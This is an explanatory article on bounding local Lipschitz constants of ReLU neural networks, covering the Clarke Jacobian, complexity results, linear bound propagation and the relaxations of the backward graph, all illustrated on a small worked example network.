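# Computing local Lipschitz constants of neural networks with linear bound propagation and branch-and-bound

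## What is a local Lipschitz constant, and why is it hard to compute?

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into another, such as a score for each class the image might belong to. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two inputs, which measures how sensitive the function is. If the constant is 4 and no input number changes by more than 0.1, no output number can change by more than 0.4. Tiny, well-chosen changes to an image can make an otherwise accurate classifier give a wrong answer, and a small Lipschitz constant limits how much such changes can affect the scores.

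A local Lipschitz constant compares only inputs from one region. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, developed a method that computes upper bounds on local constants with a guarantee that the true value is never higher. For a function f and a region X of its input space, the constant is

L(f, X) = sup ‖f(x) − f(y)‖∞ / ‖x − y‖∞, over all pairs x ≠ y in X.

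Here sup, the supremum, is the smallest number that no ratio exceeds, and ‖·‖∞, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest absolute entry of a vector. The usual region is an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an input x0, which contains every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x0 by at most ε. This ball is a square in two dimensions and a cube in three. Taking X to be the whole input space gives the global constant, which must hold for every pair of inputs, including those that are far apart or unlike any real data. It can therefore be much larger than the local constant around a particular image.

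### A small network, piece by piece

Most networks in this literature use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function σ(z) = max(z, 0). A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called its pre-activation, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The slope of the ReLU is therefore 1 when the neuron is active (its pre-activation is positive) and 0 when it is inactive (its pre-activation is negative). In any region of the input space where no neuron switches between active and inactive, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant.

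A network with two inputs and four neurons is enough to show this. Let

a = σ(x1 + x2), b = σ(x1 − x2), f = σ(a + b − 1) − σ(a − b),

with x1 and x2 both between −1 and 1. Call the two second-layer neurons c and d, in that order, so that f = c − d. Four neurons allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations of active and inactive, of which nine occur on regions of positive area:

| Where in the square | Active neurons | f | Gradient | Sum of absolute values |
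|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 > ½, 0 < x2 < x1 | a, b, c, d | 2x1 − 2x2 − 1 | (2, −2) | 4 |
| x1 > ½, −x1 < x2 < 0 | a, b, c | 2x1 − 1 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| x1 < ½, 0 < x2 < x1 | a, b, d | −2x2 | (0, −2) | 2 |
| x1 < ½, −x1 < x2 < 0 | a, b | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x2 > \|x1\|, x1 + x2 < 1 | a, d | −x1 − x2 | (−1, −1) | 2 |
| x2 > \|x1\|, x1 + x2 > 1 | a, c, d | −1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x2 < −\|x1\|, x1 − x2 > 1 | b, c | x1 − x2 − 1 | (1, −1) | 2 |
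| x2 < −\|x1\|, x1 − x2 < 1 | b | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x1 < −\|x2\| | none | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The local Lipschitz constant over the square is 4, the largest entry in the last column. The ratio reaches this value between (0.8, 0.3), where the output is 0, and (0.9, 0.2), where it is 0.4, since each input changes by 0.1. Smaller regions can have much smaller constants. The constant is 2 on the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.3, 0.1), and 0 on the ball of radius 0.2 around (−0.5, 0), where the output is 0 throughout.

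### From slopes to the constant

The last column of the table is the simplest case of a matrix norm. The Jacobian J of a function with d inputs and K outputs is the K × d matrix of its partial derivatives, with one row per output. For a single output, it is the gradient written as a row. The ℓ∞ norm of J is the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector v, with both v and Jv measured in the ℓ∞ norm. If every coordinate of v is between −1 and 1, the kth entry of Jv is largest when each coordinate is 1 or −1, with the same sign as the corresponding derivative in row k. This largest value is the sum of the absolute values in row k. The norm ‖J‖∞ is therefore the largest row sum of absolute values, which is 4 for the gradient (2, −2).

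For smooth functions it has long been known that the Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm of the Jacobian. A ReLU network is not smooth, because each neuron has a kink where its pre-activation is zero and no ordinary derivative exists there. The standard repair, due to the mathematician Frank Clarke, replaces the single derivative by a set. The Clarke Jacobian at a point x contains every limit of Jacobians taken at differentiable points that approach x, together with all weighted averages of these limits. For ReLU itself the set is {0} left of the kink, {1} right of it, and the whole interval [0, 1] at the kink. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, proved that this repair loses nothing, also for functions with several outputs:

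L(f, X) = sup ‖J‖∞, over all x in X and all J in the Clarke Jacobian at x.

The proof bounds the ratio from above and below. Along a straight line from x to y, the output changes by the integral of the derivative, so the ratio cannot exceed the largest norm of the derivative on that line. This requires the line to stay inside the region, as it does in a ball or a box. Conversely, at any differentiable point, a short enough step in the direction of greatest change gives a ratio as close as we like to the norm there. The theorem reduces a search over pairs of points to a search over single points, and all the methods that bound a Jacobian rely on it.

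Software that computes derivatives can return the wrong value at an input where a ReLU receives zero. Libraries such as PyTorch apply the chain rule, multiplying the slopes of successive layers, and PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − σ(x) + σ(−x), which equals x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch returns 2 at x = 0. They showed that this problem does not arise for networks "in general position", meaning roughly that the kinks of different neurons do not coincide by accident. For such networks, applying the chain rule with every slope from [0, 1] at each kink produces exactly the Clarke Jacobian. The weights that violate the condition form a set of measure zero.

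The example network is one of the exceptions, because the pre-activation of d is zero throughout the quarter of the square where a and b are both zero. This causes no problem here. If s_i is the slope of neuron i, the chain rule gives a gradient whose entries have absolute values summing to 2·max(|s_c − s_d|·s_a, (s_c + s_d)·s_b), which is at most 4 for any slopes between 0 and 1. More generally, the maximum over all slopes that the chain rule permits can exceed the Lipschitz constant, as in the roundabout function, but is never below it, so any upper bound on this maximum is also a sound upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

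### Certifying that a prediction cannot flip

The most direct use of a local constant is a certificate of robustness. Suppose a classifier gives its highest score to class c at the input x0, and let j be some other class. Write g for the difference between the two scores, so that the margin g(x0) is positive, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of g on the ball of radius ε around x0. For any perturbation δ with ‖δ‖∞ < ε the perturbed input lies in the ball, hence

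g(x0 + δ) ≥ g(x0) − L·‖δ‖∞.

The right-hand side is positive when ‖δ‖∞ is below g(x0)/L, so no perturbation smaller than both ε and g(x0)/L can change the order of the two scores. The perturbation must be smaller than ε because L is valid only inside the ball. Enlarging the ball relaxes that condition but may also raise L, and never lowers it, so the best certificate comes from a radius ε roughly equal to g(x0)/L.

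Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, derived the guarantee in this form for local constants and extended it to ReLU networks, whereas earlier analysis had assumed differentiable functions. They take the smallest value of margin/L over all rival classes j, so that the guarantee covers every rival. Bounding the constant of each difference g directly can give a stronger guarantee. The constant of the full score vector only limits how fast each score changes, and two scores moving in opposite directions can close a gap at twice that limit.

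If the example network's output is such a margin and x0 = (0.9, 0.2), the margin at x0 is 0.4. The ball of radius 0.1 around x0 lies inside the square, where the constant is 4, so the certified radius is 0.4/4 = 0.1. No larger radius would be correct, because the margin is zero at (0.8, 0.3), exactly 0.1 away. A sound but loose bound of 8 would give a correct certificate with a radius of only 0.05, while an underestimate of 2 would give a radius of 0.2, which is false. A certificate therefore needs an upper bound on the constant, and tightening that bound is useful because it can enlarge the certified radius.

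Lipschitz constants also appear in bounds on how well a classifier generalises to new data. They can be used to certify that a model treats similar people similarly, given a suitable metric for similarity between people.

### Two cheap answers

The quickest sound bound is the product of the layers' norms. Each weight matrix can stretch a change by at most its norm, and ReLU never stretches it, so the product bounds how much the whole network can stretch a change. In the example, the first and second layers both have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the output layer has the single row (1, −1). Each norm is 2, so the bound is 2·2·2 = 8, twice the true constant.

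The product is too large because it ignores a cancellation. When c and d are both active, a enters f once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it drops out. The last two layers together then reduce to the row (0, 2), whose norm is 2, not 4. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, analysed the corresponding loss for the Euclidean norm. For that norm, the product is exact only if, at every layer, the activation carries the direction in which one matrix stretches most into the direction in which the next matrix stretches most. In an idealised case, where these directions are random and each matrix stretches essentially one direction, they found that the product is too large by a factor of about π per activation layer. With five linear layers, and so four activation layers, the overall factor is roughly 100.

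The product also has the same value for every region. It is 8 even for the ball around (−0.5, 0), where the true constant is 0. For trained networks of practical size, the product is too large to be a useful bound. Shi and colleagues report a product of about 365 million for a six-layer convolutional network on the image dataset CIFAR-10, and they call bounds of this kind "vacuous".

Sampling can instead underestimate the constant. It involves evaluating the gradient at many random inputs and keeping the largest norm, which can never exceed the true constant but may be well below it. In the example, the piece with norm 4 covers about 9 per cent of the square, and 20 random points all miss it about one time in seven. CLEVER, a 2018 method by Weng and colleagues, is meant to correct this underestimate. According to the systematic review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), it samples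 gradient norms near an input, fits an extreme value distribution to the largest of them, and uses the distribution's end point as the estimate. This estimate is not guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound on the true constant.

Jordan and Dimakis could measure all these errors because they had an exact solver for small networks. They tested networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and somewhat wider networks trained on synthetic data with ten inputs.

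| Estimate | Ones and sevens, error against exact value | Synthetic data, error against exact value |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient norm | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | −37% | +28% |
| Product of layer norms | +213% | +997% |

The product in this comparison used Euclidean layer norms and a conversion factor of √d for d inputs, so part of its excess may come from the conversion. The sign change in the middle row is a more serious problem for anyone who wants a certificate, because the same estimator underestimates the true value on one kind of network and overestimates it on another, and the user can't tell which from its output.

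### Why no fast method can be exact

Listing the linear pieces was enough to find the constant in the example, and the same procedure works in principle for any ReLU network. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives its running time. For a network with d inputs and ℓ layers of at most n neurons each, the time grows like n^((ℓ−1)d), times a polynomial in the size of the network's description. The difficulty comes from the exponent, which increases with both the number of inputs and the number of layers. Even a single hidden layer of 100 neurons on ten inputs can divide the input space into about 19 trillion pieces.

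Scaman and Virmaux showed that this blow-up is hard to avoid in general. Even for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, deciding whether the global constant in the Euclidean norm is at most a given number is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would yield one for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Their proof encodes a known NP-hard problem, minimising a concave quadratic function over a hypercube. The theorem covers only exact values and leaves open whether an efficient algorithm could always get within, say, 10 per cent. Scaman and Virmaux also note that a plain grid search does well with up to about five inputs.

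Jordan and Dimakis showed that the local Lipschitz constant is hard even to approximate. Their result covers networks with a single output and the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, the second of which is used here. It relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that the satisfiability problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network's description. The proof takes the problem of finding the largest set of mutually unconnected nodes in a graph, which is itself very hard to approximate, and encodes it in a network that needs only two hidden layers. Every fast method with sound bounds, including linear bound propagation, must therefore give very loose bounds on some networks.

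Both theorems let the number of inputs grow without limit, so they don't rule out an algorithm that is fast when there are few inputs. Researchers listed the existence of such an algorithm as an open problem at the learning theory conference COLT in 2025. Froese and colleagues answered in the negative by proving that, for one hidden layer, computing the global constant exactly is W[1]-hard in the input dimension for every ℓp norm. This means there is presumably no algorithm whose running time is a fixed-degree polynomial in the network size times a factor that depends only on the dimension. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the dimension has to appear in the exponent of the network size, much as it does in plain enumeration.

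Their reduction is from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose nodes have k colours contains k mutually connected nodes, one of each colour. It builds a network with k + 1 inputs. Each of the first k inputs selects a node of one colour by its position, and the network contains a small bump function for every colour and every pair of colours, T in total. The last input shifts all the others together, so the slopes of the bumps add up along it. If the graph contains such a set of nodes, all T bumps can be on their rising side at once, and the constant is at least 8T². Otherwise at least one bump is always flat, and the constant is at most 8T² − 8. Computing the constant therefore decides whether the graph contains such a set.

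With two hidden layers, even approximating the Lipschitz constant within any constant factor is hard in the same sense. Applying one more ReLU to a network's output gives a function that is zero everywhere unless the original output is positive somewhere. A zero function has Lipschitz constant 0, and an estimate that is correct up to any factor must be 0 exactly when the true constant is 0. If the number of layers can grow, the problem is NP-hard for networks with a single input.

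A Lipschitz constant can still be hard to compute when the inputs are restricted to a region. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) proves hardness for Euclidean constants on both the unit ball and the whole space. The networks in that proof have no bias terms, so each linear piece covers a cone that reaches the origin. The unit ball therefore overlaps every piece, and every slope of the network occurs inside it.

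Those networks are input-convex, meaning that all weights after the first layer are non-negative, which makes the function convex. Some Lipschitz constants are easier to compute for this class. Froese and colleagues compute the ℓ1 constant in polynomial time, and the ℓ∞ constant in time 2^d times a polynomial by solving one linear program for each combination of signs that the gradient's entries can have. The ℓ∞ computation is feasible for ten inputs but not for an image. For the norms strictly between ℓ1 and ℓ∞, including the Euclidean norm, Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) proved in *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* that exact computation remains hard despite convexity, although approximation to a fixed accuracy is feasible when there are few inputs.

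These results all concern the worst case, and their proofs use networks built to be difficult. The computation needed for a particular network and region depends largely on the number of unstable neurons, those whose pre-activation can take both signs within the region. With u unstable neurons, there are at most 2^u combinations of slopes to consider. The example network has no unstable neurons on the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.9, 0.2). All four neurons are active throughout the ball, so the Jacobian is constant there and its norm, 4, is the exact local Lipschitz constant. Jordan and Dimakis note that the solvers they use for exact values usually finish much faster than the worst case, though they do not expect them to scale to large image classifiers. Those networks have too many unstable neurons to enumerate the combinations of slopes, so a fast method has to bound all the possible combinations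 together.

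## How can a technique for bounding outputs be made to bound a Jacobian?

Programs that verify neural networks already treat many combinations of slopes together, but they do it to bound the network's output. Given a region of inputs, they compute a range certain to contain every output the network can produce there. Linear bound propagation obtains this range by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines, so that the whole network lies between two linear functions of its input. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, the version on which most later work builds. Shi and colleagues observed that the Jacobian, much like the network's output, is computed by a chain of simple steps, so the same procedure can bound it.

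### Two lines around each ReLU

Suppose the pre-activation z of a neuron lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0 the ReLU equals z, and if u ≤ 0 it equals zero, so in both cases it is already linear. For an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, the linear relaxation is

αz ≤ σ(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval and is the lowest valid linear upper bound. The lower line passes through the origin with slope α. In the example network, the pre-activations of a and b both range from −2 to 2, so their upper line is z/2 + 1.

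No value of α is best for every purpose. Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 when u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, always made the lower line parallel to the upper one. On two large networks trained on images, Zhang and colleagues' rule increased the average certified radius by 19 to 26 per cent. A later variant, α-CROWN, searches for good values of α by gradient descent (LeCates and Wu, 2026, *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*). Every α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time.

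### From the output back to the input

The procedure starts from the quantity to be bounded and works back to the input, one layer at a time. At each stage, it has a linear expression in the outputs of some layer. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with a positive coefficient by its upper line and each neuron with a negative coefficient by its lower line, which can only raise the expression. It then writes the pre-activations as linear functions of the previous layer's outputs, which gives a linear expression one layer further back, and repeats until only the inputs remain. For a lower bound, the two lines swap roles.

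Take the pre-activation of c, which is a + b − 1. Both coefficients are positive, so both neurons get the upper line:

a + b − 1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 − 1 = x1 + 1.

The last step turns this linear function into a number. Over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x0, the largest value of a linear function A·x is A·x0 + ε‖A‖₁, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The function reaches this maximum when each input moves by ε in the direction that increases the function. The square is the ball of radius 1 around the origin, so the bound is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

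Interval arithmetic, which tracks only a minimum and a maximum for each neuron, gives an upper bound of 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. It allows a and b to both be 2 at once, although a is 2 only when x2 = 1 and b is 2 only when x2 = −1. The linear expression avoids this contradiction because its two x2 terms cancel. Its bound is still above the true maximum of 1 because the upper lines overestimate a and b. At x1 = 1, x2 = 0, for example, a and b are both 1, but their upper lines are at 1.5.

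The pre-activation of d is a − b. Since b has a negative coefficient, the upper bound uses b's lower line. With α = 0, this upper bound is (x1 + x2)/2 + 1. Its maximum is 2, which is exact here. By symmetry, the lower bound is −2.

The choice of α can also make linear propagation looser than interval propagation. For the lower bound on a + b − 1, α = 0 gives the exact value, −1. Zhang and colleagues' rule breaks the tie between u = 2 and |l| = 2 by choosing α = 1, which gives 2x1 − 1 and a lower bound of −3. Both bounds are sound, so a program can keep the tighter one. With the better choice, the pre-activation bounds are [−1, 2] for c and [−2, 2] for d. All four hidden neurons are unstable.

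One more layer shows what the procedure retains. To bound f = c − d from below, replace c by αz and d by its upper line. With α = ½ the result is

f ≥ (a + b − 1)/2 − (a − b)/2 − 1 = b − 1.5 ≥ −1.5.

The two occurrences of *a* cancel, as they do in the network when *c* and *d* are both active. With α = 0 or α = 1 for *c*, they do not cancel, and the best bound is −2, below the true minimum of −1.

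### Bounds that depend on earlier bounds

The lines that bound a neuron's activation require bounds on its pre-activation, so the procedure must bound the earlier layers first. Loose bounds on those layers also loosen the final result. In the example, the upper bound on f is 2.25 with the interval bound of 3 on c's pre-activation, and 2 with the linear bound of 2. Even the exact bound of 1 would give an upper bound of 1.5 on f, whose true maximum is 1.

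The tightest option is to treat each hidden neuron as an output and run a separate backward pass from it. Zhang and colleagues put the time complexity at order m²n³ for a network with m layers of n neurons each, since a pass for one layer takes up to order mn³ operations and every layer needs one. They could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. To avoid unnecessary passes, LeCates and Wu first compute interval bounds, which are exact for the first layer, and then run backward passes only for layers that still have unstable neurons. CROWN-IBP needs less computation but is less precise, because it uses interval bounds for all the hidden layers and runs only the final backward pass.

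The procedure also works when the layers don't form a single chain. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes it for any computation graph, which is a diagram of elementary operations with arrows showing where each result goes. If several later operations use a result, the procedure adds up the coefficients arriving from all of them before moving further back. The paper compares this to backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, which also traverses the graph from the end and takes a similar amount of time, but passes back derivatives instead of linear bounds. The procedure can handle any operation that has a linear relaxation, and this generality allows it to bound a Jacobian.

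### The backward graph

Write W_1, …, W_n for the weight matrices and z_i for the pre-activations of layer i. Let J_i be the Jacobian of the network's output with respect to the values that enter layer i. Nothing follows the last layer, so J_n = W_n. The chain rule then gives, for each earlier layer,

J_i = J_{i+1} Δ_i W_i,

where Δ_i is a diagonal matrix with the ReLU slopes of layer i on its diagonal. After the last of these steps, J_1 is the Jacobian of the whole network. The example network has W_3 = (1, −1), and both W_2 and W_1 have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). With s_a, s_b, s_c and s_d for the four slopes, the steps are:

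| Matrix | Entries |
|---|---|
| J_3 | (1, −1) |
| J_3 Δ_2 | (s_c, −s_d) |
| J_2 | (s_c − s_d, s_c + s_d) |
| J_2 Δ_1 | ((s_c − s_d)s_a, (s_c + s_d)s_b) |
| J_1 | the sum and the difference of the two entries above |

If all slopes are 1, J_2 is (0, 2) and J_1 is (2, −2), whose norm is 4.

Shi and colleagues append these steps, followed by the norm of J_1, to the network's computation graph. They call the new part the backward graph and the original network the forward graph. The backward graph depends on the forward graph because each slope is determined by the sign of a pre-activation. The slope is 0 if the forward bounds show the neuron to be inactive, 1 if they show it to be active, and anything in [0, 1] if the neuron is unstable. Multiplying by W_i is linear and needs no relaxation. The norm and the product of a Jacobian entry and an uncertain slope are nonlinear, so each needs its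 own linear bounds.

Because of these dependencies, the method first computes the forward pre-activation bounds, which determine which slopes are uncertain. It then computes lower and upper bounds on the entries of J_{n−1}, then J_{n−2}, and so on down to J_1, because the lines for a product depend on the range of the Jacobian entry in it. On the full square, for example, the entries of J_2 have the ranges [−1, 1] and [0, 2]. The final pass starts at the norm and goes from J_1 to J_n, towards the network's output, which is the opposite direction to a pass that bounds outputs. J_n is the known matrix W_n, so substituting it turns the linear expression into a number. The input x no longer appears, so no last step over the ball is needed.

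For a ReLU network, the forward bounds affect the backward graph only through their signs. Lowering the upper bound on c's pre-activation from 3 to 2 changes nothing on the full square, since c is unstable either way. On the ball of radius 0.2 around (0.2, 0), however, intervals give an upper bound of 0.2, which leaves c unstable, so the slopes permit a Jacobian of norm 4. Linear propagation gives an upper bound of −0.1, which proves that c is inactive and limits the norm to 2, the true local Lipschitz constant on that ball.

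The construction also applies beyond Lipschitz constants, and Li and colleagues attach a gradient node to each operation in the same way to bound derivatives in control problems. For example, proving that a system is stable can require bounds on the gradient of an energy-like function over a region of states.

### Why extra matrices do no harm

Writing x as 2x − σ(x) + σ(−x) shows how the chain rule can produce matrices outside the Clarke Jacobian. If the two ReLUs have slopes s and t, the chain rule gives the derivative 2 − s − t. Just to the right of zero, s = 1 and t = 0, and just to the left, s = 0 and t = 1. The slopes add up to 1 on both sides, so the derivative is 1. But at zero the chain rule lets s and t vary independently between 0 and 1, so the result can be any number from 0 to 2.

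*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, the LipMIP paper by Jordan and Dimakis, shows why this problem is rare. In a network in general position, a point on the kinks of k neurons touches 2^k linear pieces, one for each combination of active and inactive neurons. Every choice of zeros and ones for the slopes therefore gives the Jacobian of one of these pieces, and slopes in between give averages of those Jacobians. In 2x − σ(x) + σ(−x), by contrast, the two neurons share a kink, and only two of the four combinations occur beside it.

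An upper bound remains sound even for networks that are not in general position. Every extreme matrix of the Clarke Jacobian, meaning one that is not an average of others in the set, is a limit of ordinary Jacobians at nearby points. A norm is convex, so it reaches its maximum over the set at an extreme matrix. The supremum of the norm over differentiable points therefore equals the local Lipschitz constant. *LipBaB* (2021), which presents another exact solver, also leaves out the non-differentiable points.

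At any point inside a linear piece, a neuron with a non-zero pre-activation has a slope of 0 or 1, and sound forward bounds guarantee that the permitted range includes that slope. If a neuron's pre-activation is zero throughout the piece, as d's is wherever a and b are both inactive, the gradient of that pre-activation is also zero, so the neuron's slope doesn't affect the Jacobian. The method therefore bounds a set of matrices that includes the true Jacobian of every piece. Any other matrices in the set can raise the maximum but never lower it.

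LeCates and Wu point out that current verifiers, including their own, compute in floating-point arithmetic, so the verifiers' guarantees hold only up to rounding errors.

### What free slopes lose

The slopes in the network all depend on the same input, so they cannot vary independently. The backward graph drops this dependence and lets the slope of each unstable neuron take any value in [0, 1]. For example, the true Lipschitz constant of 2x − σ(x) + σ(−x) is 1, but both neurons are unstable on every interval around zero, so independent slopes allow a derivative of 2. Shrinking the interval doesn't help as long as zero remains inside it.

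The example network shows the same loss on the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.35, 0.5). Throughout this ball, a and d are active, while b and c are unstable but never active together. When b is active and x2 is positive, a + b = 2x1, which is at most 0.9 in the ball, but c is active only when a + b exceeds 1. The pieces in the ball have gradients (0, −2), (−1, −1) and (0, 0), so the local Lipschitz constant is 2. Free slopes allow s_b = s_c = 1, for which the chain rule gives the gradient (2, −2), with norm 4, from a piece outside the ball. Even perfect maximisation over the free slopes would therefore return twice the true constant, before linear bounds replace any product or norm.

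Letting the slopes vary freely does not always loosen the bound. On the full square, some input produces the combination of slopes with the largest norm, so the maximum over free slopes is the true value, 4. But the backward graph of a ReLU network depends on the region only through the forward pass's label for each neuron (active, inactive or unstable), so two balls with the same labels get the same bound even if their true constants differ. LipMIP avoids this by encoding the forward and backward computations in one optimisation problem, where a single input determines all the slopes, but its running time can grow exponentially.

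## How are the nonlinear steps in the Jacobian replaced by straight lines?

Two kinds of step in the backward graph are nonlinear. At an unstable neuron, the chain rule multiplies a Jacobian entry, which varies over the region, by a slope that can be anywhere from 0 to 1. At the end of the graph, the norm adds up the absolute values of the entries in a row. Shi and colleagues bound both steps with straight lines, so a linear expression can pass through them from the norm to the last weight matrix.

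### One entry times one slope

For a neuron in layer i, let J be its entry in J_{i+1}, let [L, U] be the range that an earlier pass found for J, and let s be the neuron's slope. The procedure needs linear functions of J that bound the product P = J·s from below and above, because it next rewrites J in terms of entries closer to the output.

An active neuron has P = J and an inactive one has P = 0, so neither needs a relaxation. For an unstable neuron, the sign of J matters. If J is positive, P runs from 0 (at s = 0) to J (at s = 1). If J is negative, P runs from J to 0. Together these cases give Proposition 2 of Shi and colleagues:

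min(J, 0) ≤ P ≤ max(J, 0).

Every value between these limits occurs for some slope, so no tighter bound in terms of J alone exists. On a graph of P against J, the possible pairs fill two triangles that touch at the origin. If J cannot change sign, only one triangle remains, and its edges are already straight. If J can be negative or positive, the upper and lower boundaries both have a kink at zero, so the procedure has to replace them with straight lines.

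The upper boundary, max(J, 0), is the ReLU function applied to J. The lower boundary is −σ(−J), which is the same graph turned by 180 degrees about the origin. Shi and colleagues therefore insert two ReLU nodes into the backward graph at each such product and reuse the relaxation that verifiers already have. They need only its upper line, since a lower bound on −σ(−J) is minus an upper bound on σ(−J). That line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and applied to the two boundaries it gives Proposition 3:

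L(U − J)/(U − L) ≤ P ≤ U(J − L)/(U − L), for L < 0 < U.

The upper line runs from (L, 0) to (U, U) and the lower line from (L, L) to (U, 0). For J between −1 and 1, for example, they are (J + 1)/2 and (J − 1)/2. The full set of cases is:

| Neuron | Range of J | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | any | 0 | 0 |
| Active | any | J | J |
| Unstable | L ≥ 0 | 0 | J |
| Unstable | U ≤ 0 | J | 0 |
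| Unstable | L < 0 < U | L(U − J)/(U − L) | U(J − L)/(U − L) |

Only the last row adds pairs of J and P that no slope in [0, 1] can produce.

### The area between the lines

The vertical distance between the two sloping lines changes linearly from −L at the left end of the range to U at the right end, so its average is (U − L)/2. Since the range has width U − L, the lines enclose an area of (U − L)²/2.

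The interval relaxation keeps only the bounds L ≤ P ≤ U. Its two horizontal lines enclose an area of (U − L)², exactly twice as much. *RecurJac* (2018), an earlier algorithm for bounding Jacobians, uses these lines when the sign of J is uncertain.

The two triangles of possible pairs have a total area of (L² + U²)/2, so the sloping lines add an area of |L|·U. The table compares three ranges of the same width.

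| Range of J | Possible pairs | Sloping lines | Horizontal lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| [−0.5, 1.5] | 1.25 | 2 | 4 |
| [−0.1, 1.9] | 1.81 | 2 | 4 |

The sloping lines add the most unnecessary area when the range is symmetric about zero. When the sign of J is almost certain, as in the last row, the sloping lines are nearly exact, while the horizontal lines still enclose more than twice the necessary area.

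The same lines follow from McCormick relaxation, a standard way to bound the product of two variables. Since U − J and s are non-negative, their product is too, so J·s ≤ U·s. Similarly, (J − L)(1 − s) ≥ 0 gives J·s ≤ J − L + L·s. Both bounds still contain the unknown slope s. Setting s to its worst value, 1, in the first bound gives the horizontal line P ≤ U. Averaging the two bounds with weight −L/(U − L) on the first and U/(U − L) on the second cancels the terms in s and gives a tighter bound, the upper line of Proposition 3.

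### Why no valid line is tighter

Shi and colleagues prove in Theorem 4 that these lines are the best possible. A line is a valid upper bound if it is at least J·s for every J in [L, U] and every s in [0, 1]. Every other valid upper line lies strictly above the one in Proposition 3 whenever L < J < U. The corresponding statement holds for lower lines.

Suppose L < 0 < U. At J = L, the slope s = 0 gives P = 0, so a valid upper line must be at least 0 there. At J = U, the slope s = 1 gives P = U, so the line must be at least U there. The line of Proposition 3 takes exactly these two values. Any other valid upper line is at least as high at both ends and, because both lines are straight, lies strictly above it everywhere in between.

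The cases that constrain the lower line are s = 1 at J = L, where P = L, and s = 0 at J = U, where P = 0. The same subtraction completes the argument.

The relaxation of an ordinary ReLU neuron has no such unique optimum, because the slope α of its lower line can be chosen freely. ReLU bends upwards, so a line below it can pivot about the kink, while the lowest line above it must pass through the two ends of the graph. For the product, the upper boundary bends upwards and the lower boundary bends downwards, so the tightest line on each side must pass through the two ends of its boundary. The backward relaxation therefore has no parameter to tune, and a program can compute it directly from L and U.

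### What the theorem does not promise

Theorem 4 is about a single neuron with a given range [L, U] and a slope that may take any value in [0, 1]. It does not imply that the final bound on the Lipschitz constant is the tightest possible, or even close to the true value.

One reason is that the range from L to U may be too wide. Tighter values of L and U would give tighter lines, but the theorem doesn't give a way to find them.

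A second reason is that the slopes are not really free. According to *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, a correct rule must select slopes consistently throughout the computation. The bound-propagation method does not do this, and Theorem 4 assumes the slopes are free.

This loss can account for the whole error. It does so on the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.35, 0.5), where free slopes give 4 instead of 2. The Jacobian entries at the two unstable neurons, b and c, are always positive there, so the lines for the products are exact and the sloping case doesn't occur.

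The third reason is that a line can be tighter over its whole range and still lead to a looser final bound. This can happen even with ordinary output bounds for the example network. Suppose an exact method gives the range [−1, 1] for the pre-activation z of c on the full square. The tightest upper line, c ≤ (z + 1)/2, leads to f ≤ 1.5. The horizontal line c ≤ 1, combined with d ≥ 0, gives f ≤ 1, which is the true maximum. The sloping line is lower wherever z is below 1, but the next substitution replaces z by its upper bound x1 + 1, which can reach 2, where the sloping line is at 1.5. The same can happen in the backward graph if the range [L, U] comes from a tighter method than the substitution that follows.

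One of Shi and colleagues' own tests shows why the theorem should not be overinterpreted. For a network of depth two with 32 neurons per hidden layer, the exact constant was 15.42. Their method returned 16.00 before any branch-and-bound, whereas *RecurJac* returned 15.45. They do not explain the difference. On the deeper networks in the same test, their bounds were lower than *RecurJac*'s.

### The norm as one linear expression

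The remaining nonlinear step is the absolute value. Its graph bends upwards, so over any range [L, U] it lies on or below the chord, the straight line that joins its two end points. This is Proposition 1 of Shi and colleagues:

|J| ≤ A·J + |L| − A·L, where A = (|U| − |L|)/(U − L).

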